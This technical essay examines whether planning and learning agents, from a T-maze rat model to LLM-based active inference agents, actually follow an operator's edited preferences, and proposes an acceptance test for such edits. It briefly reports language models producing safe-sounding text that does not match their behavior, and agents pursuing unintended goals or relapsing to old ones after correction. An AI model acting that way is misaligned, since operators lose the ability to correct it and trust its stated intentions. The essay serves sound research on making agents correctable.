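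In one test, the agent had to reach a corner by going through a small hole in a wall. Early in training, the network's output was uncertain and the planner mostly determined the route. By the end, planning had a "negligible influence" on the route. On a simulated running task, the network and planner together learned faster and performed better than either alone, though Tschantz and colleagues suspect that the planner was weaker than in earlier studies because they used smaller settings.

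The planner's small influence does little harm while the preferences stay fixed, since a well-trained network and a planner with the same reward should agree. After an edit, however, the planner has to find actions far from the network's proposal, which is hard when that proposal is narrow. Suppose the rat's action is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the network proposes −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The operator swaps the preferences, so the rat should now go right. The highest of 500 samples will typically be about three standard deviations above the average, at −0.5. Even if the planner centers its next proposal on the highest sample in every round, it never gets past −0.2 if the spread halves each time. If the spread stays at 0.1, it crosses zero in the third round. An untrained network that proposed 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give the planner about 80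 samples above 0.5 in the first round.

Tschantz and colleagues expect the planner to regain influence when the environment changes, and mention preliminary experiments that confirm it. An edit to the preferences may be harder to handle, because every state looks the same as before, whereas a changed environment can put the agent in unfamiliar states where the network is less certain. They also suggest skipping the planner once the network is certain enough, which would save time but leave the network without a planner to correct it.

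The designer can prevent most of this by always drawing some of the samples from a wide distribution that ignores the network. That reduces the savings, but only a little if the share is small. The agent also trains on both what it did and the sequences its planner imagined, including the bad ones, which should help the network catch up. After an edit, these sequences could help the rat's critic in the same way as a relabeled replay buffer, if the program computes the imagined rewards from the new preferences.

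### Storing future visits and multiplying by the preference

An agent can also do the slow part of planning in advance without committing to a goal. The successor representation is a table $M$ of how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future, starting from each possible state, with later visits counting for less. If $T$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under some fixed way of behaving, and $\lambda$ is the discount per step, then

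$$M = I + \lambda T + \lambda^2T^2 + \dots = (I-\lambda T)^{-1} \qquad\qquad v = M\,u$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The list $u$ holds the immediate value of each state under the current preferences, and $v$ the long-run value. An edit changes $u$, and one multiplication gives the new $v$.

The problem is that $M$ depends on how the agent behaved when it built the table. Suppose there are three squares in a row and the agent can move left or right, staying where it is if it hits a wall. Its goal was the right-hand square, so it learned $M$ while always moving right. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the expected visits are:

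| Starting square | Visits to left, middle and right if the agent always moves right | Visits if it moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.47, 0.40, 0.13 |
| Middle | 0, 1, 1 | 0.40, 1.20, 0.40 |
| Right | 0, 0, 2 | 0.13, 0.40, 1.47 |

The operator now moves the goal to the left-hand square, giving it a value of 1 and the others 0. The long-run value of each square is then the first number in its list. An agent in the middle compares 1 on the left with 0 on the right and goes left immediately. But an agent in the right-hand square has no reason to leave, because that square and the middle one both have a long-run value of 0. The middle square's value is 0 because the table still contains the assumption that an agent there will go right.

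A milder edit can also fail when the agent is in the middle. If the operator gives the left square a value of 1 and lowers the right one to 0.7, the old table gives 1.35 for the left and 1.4 for the right. The agent therefore goes right, even though going left and staying there would be worth 2.

Millidge and Buckley (2022), in *Successor Representation Active Inference*, avoid the influence of old goals by computing $M$ from the agent's B array, assuming that the agent moves at random. They multiply the result by the expected free energy of each state. In the example, the last column shows that such an agent would go left from every square. However, the agent evaluates states as if its later choices would be random. Suppose a room has two exits, one to cheese worth 2 and one to a shock worth −3, and the agent knows which is which. Ignoring the discount, the room's value in the table is −0.5,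 so the agent would rather stay outside and find nothing. A planner would value the room at 2 because it would choose the exit to the cheese. Millidge and Buckley acknowledge that the assumed behavior can greatly affect the values and that they had no theoretical basis for choosing it.

The work of computing $M$ grows roughly with the cube of the number of states, but the agent does it only once. The standard planner looked seven steps ahead and failed on larger grids because the goal was too far away. The new agent could handle these grids, but the matrix calculation often became unstable. The paper's remedy was to raise the discount above 1, to 5 on larger grids. With a discount of 5, the entries for each state add up to −0.25, so they no longer describe visits and an operator can't check them for plausibility.

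*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* reports a direct test in which the goal moved from room to room in a four-room grid. Two agents with successor representations headed for each new goal right away, while a Q-learning agent had to unlearn its old values first. This is good evidence that the design works in a small world. The two agents learned their tables by exploring at random, so their experience didn't favor an earlier goal. But if an agent keeps updating its table $M$ while it pursues a goal, the table will come to resemble the middle column above.

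One of the two agents also groups squares into rooms and plans routes between them, which makes learning much faster. It values a room by adding up the values of its squares. An operator who edits its preferences should account for the number of squares in each room, because a room with 20 squares worth 0.1 each can outrank a room with a single square worth 1.

### Giving the preference to the policy network

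A policy network can follow a changed preference in a single pass if it receives the preference as an input. During training, the designer varies the goal, and the network learns which action suits each combination of situation and goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) argues that such a network is likely to handle new goals better than one that copies an expert pursuing a fixed reward.

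That is probably right, but the network learns to use the goal only as far as training requires. Suppose the rat's network receives C as an input, and the designer trains it with cheese values between 1 and 3 and shock values between −3 and −1. Cheese always has the higher value, so a network that ignores C does as well in training as one that uses it. If the operator later swaps the two values, the rat may keep choosing the cheese. To prevent this, the designer has to train the network on preferences that call for different actions in the same situation.

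Recent experiments give some idea of how far these networks can go beyond their training goals:

- *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on goals in one quarter of a workspace and tested them on the whole of it. Both methods in the comparison did worse than when they had trained on goals from everywhere. The one with built-in rotational symmetry, which can treat a goal on the left as a rotated version of one on the right, lost less.
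- In *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations to put a mug on a plate. It failed more often as the plate moved away from its training positions. The new method coped with larger distances than a standard one, which often failed to pick up the mug at all, even though the mug was in its usual place.
- *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) trained robot control models on 45 simulated tasks and tested them on five new ones. The success rates were 69.9% and 59.3%, depending on the base model.

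The last result shows that a network can sometimes follow goals it never trained on, so it's a little too strict to say that it can follow only goals like those in training. But a correction that fails 30 or 40% of the time isn't reliable, and the new tasks still came from the same benchmark. The mug experiment shows that when an operator changes only the end of a task, the new goal can disrupt steps that should have stayed the same.

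An agent may also fail at a task even when its training data cover every part of it. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) distinguishes goals that a single demonstrator reached from goals that require joining pieces of different demonstrations. If one demonstrator walked from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the data cover the whole route from the kitchen to the garden, but a network that trains on each walk separately gets no examples that start in the kitchen with the garden as the goal. The paper adds such goals to the training.

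A network may also respond to an unfamiliar goal by competently pursuing a different one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied which goals agents pursue outside their training environments, using more than 100 training procedures and over 250 test environments for each. It offers a method for predicting these goals from the training procedure. It also notes that researchers know fairly little about how successive stages of training combine, which matters for an operator who retrains an agent to correct it, because retraining adds another stage.

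### A neural encoder in front of a discrete agent

A designer can also keep the discrete agent, with its explicit C, and use a network only to turn raw inputs into the agent's observations. pymdp's *Training a neural network to transform continuous into discrete observations* does this for an agent on a line of five positions. The agent can move back, stay or move forward, and C gives the last position a value of 8. Each position produces a noisy point on a plane, and a small network assigns the point to one of five categories, which the agent receives as its observation.

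The notebook fixes A, B and C and trains only the encoder, which takes about five seconds and doesn't use the true positions. The training objective rewards categories that fit the agent's model and that follow one another as B predicts. C isn't part of this objective, so an operator can edit C afterwards without retraining the encoder, and the agent will plan from the new values.

The meaning of the new values depends on the encoder. In the notebook, the encoder's reported accuracy rose from 58% to 95%, and that of the inferred position from 49% to 96%. But these figures use whichever of the 120 possible matchings between the five categories and the five positions gives the highest accuracy. An encoder that perfectly separated the positions but numbered them wrongly would score 100%, and editing the entry for position 4 would then send the agent to a different position.

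In this example a reversed numbering is unlikely because it would conflict with B, in which moving forward raises the position number. The trained agent did move forward to the last position and stay there, but this is only weak evidence about the encoder. The program gave the agent its starting position, and moving forward at every step was enough to produce this behavior.

In other worlds, the agent's actions aren't enough to determine which label belongs to which observation. If an encoder for the T-maze swapped the labels for cheese and shock, and also those for the two cues, the rat's observations would fit its model just as well. The rat would then infer that the cheese was in the wrong arm, and a high value for "cheese" in C would lead it to the shock. The designer needs at least a few labeled examples to rule out such a swap.

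The meaning of an entry in C can also drift after the edit. If the encoder keeps training as lighting or cameras change, the boundary between two categories may move while C stays the same. The encoder also has to put anything new, such as stale cheese, into an existing category, so the operator can't give it a separate value without adding a category and retraining. Freezing the encoder prevents drift but not misclassification. It is safer to keep a fixed set of labeled inputs and check after every update that the encoder still assigns each one to the right category, without rematching categories to labels.

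### Preferences written as sentences

Wen proposes replacing the arrays with text for a large language model. A becomes statements about what the agent should observe, B becomes statements about what its actions do, and C becomes a list of value statements, such as "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases." The model proposes plans and compares them in words, once in terms of information gain and preferences and once in terms of ambiguity and risk. It revises its reasoning until the two comparisons agree. In a hierarchy of such agents, each level gives preferences to the one below, with human values at the top.

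Wen argues that in complex environments numeric arrays are no more transparent than network weights, and that designing them takes expertise most people don't have. This is true of some arrays, such as the 3,200 unlabeled counts that Pepper agents learn. It is less convincing for labeled arrays, such as the rat's entries for cheese and shock, because a person can calculate what an edit will do. The sentence "Prefer cheese and avoid shocks" is easier to read, but nobody can calculate the effect of editing it in a similar way.

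The sentence also affects behavior only through a trained network, so this design is a version of giving the preference to the policy as an input. Language models train on far more varied instructions than robot policies do, and will probably follow more unfamiliar ones. But their training also gives them tendencies that no sentence in C mentions, such as finishing the task. If a new preference conflicts with one of these, the design doesn't ensure that the model will follow the preference. Comparing plans in two ways protects little against this, since the same model makes both comparisons and may have the same bias in each. In discussing related work, Wen acknowledges that models may learn to produce safe-sounding text that doesn't match their behavior.

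The paper proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles, but reports no results. The planned measurements include how agents respond to human feedback during a task and how far they drift from their original constraints. These measurements would be useful because other parts of the design could undo a change to an agent's preferences. The agents store past experiences, prompt templates and tools, some of which may describe the old goal. When prediction errors persist, a high-level agent can create new agents with different preferences.

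A designer could combine the two approaches by having a language model translate an operator's sentence into values for a labeled C, which an ordinary planner then uses. The operator could check the numbers before the agent acts. This would limit the model's influence on the agent's choices, but the design works only where a discrete agent is good enough for the task.

### An acceptance test

Any of these designs can seem editable from its description but fail when run, so an operator needs a test. Outcome devaluation is a good starting point, and with software the experimenter can switch learning off instead of withholding the outcome.

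1. Choose situations in which the old and new preferences call for different actions and the agent knows how to reach both outcomes. Include every kind of starting point. The three-square agent above passes the test in the middle and fails it on the right.
2. Make two copies of the trained agent and edit the preference in one. Train a third agent from the start on the new preference, or use a slow but thorough planner, to show what a successful edit would look like.
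3. Switch off all learning, including updates to counts, caches and network weights. Leave perception on, since the agent still has to work out where it is. Clear any conversation history between trials.
4. Record the choices of all three agents. Count how often each one chooses the newly preferred outcome, because an edited agent may abandon the old outcome without pursuing the new one.
5. Switch learning back on in the edited and unedited copies. Measure how long the edited copy takes to match the third agent, and keep going to see whether it returns to its old behavior.

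A simple score for the fourth step is the share of the intended change that actually happened:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{edited}-p_{old}}{p_{new}-p_{old}}$$

Each $p$ is the share of trials in which an agent chooses the newly preferred outcome. If the unedited copy chooses it in 2% of trials, the edited copy in 50% and the third agent in 98%, the score is 0.5.

The two phases together help to locate a fault:

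| With learning off | With learning on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | Keeps following it | The agent acts from its current preference |
| Follows the edit | Returns to its old behavior | Learned preference counts or a higher level restored the old preference |
| Ignores the edit | Follows it after a delay | A policy network, critic or habit had to catch up |
| Ignores the edit | Still ignores it | A network doesn't receive the preference, a critic is stuck, or the edit went to the wrong copy |
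| Follows it only in some situations | Varies | Stored visits reflect the old goal, or the new goal is too unlike those in training |

The second phase has to be long enough to reveal a return to the old preference. In the earlier example of learned preferences, the rat with swapped counts needed 148 observations of cheese before its old preference caught up with the new one, so a test of 100 trials would have missed the relapse. The first phase also needs many trials, because even 300 varied trials without a mistake show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Repeating one situation adds no information if the agent always makes the same choice in it.

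The goal-change experiment in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* already covers part of this test. Its Q-learning agent kept learning after each change, so the results show how long it took to recover but not how it would have behaved without further learning. It would take fairly little work to compare several of these designs by running the same experiment with learning switched off, and then again with a policy network that takes the goal as an input.
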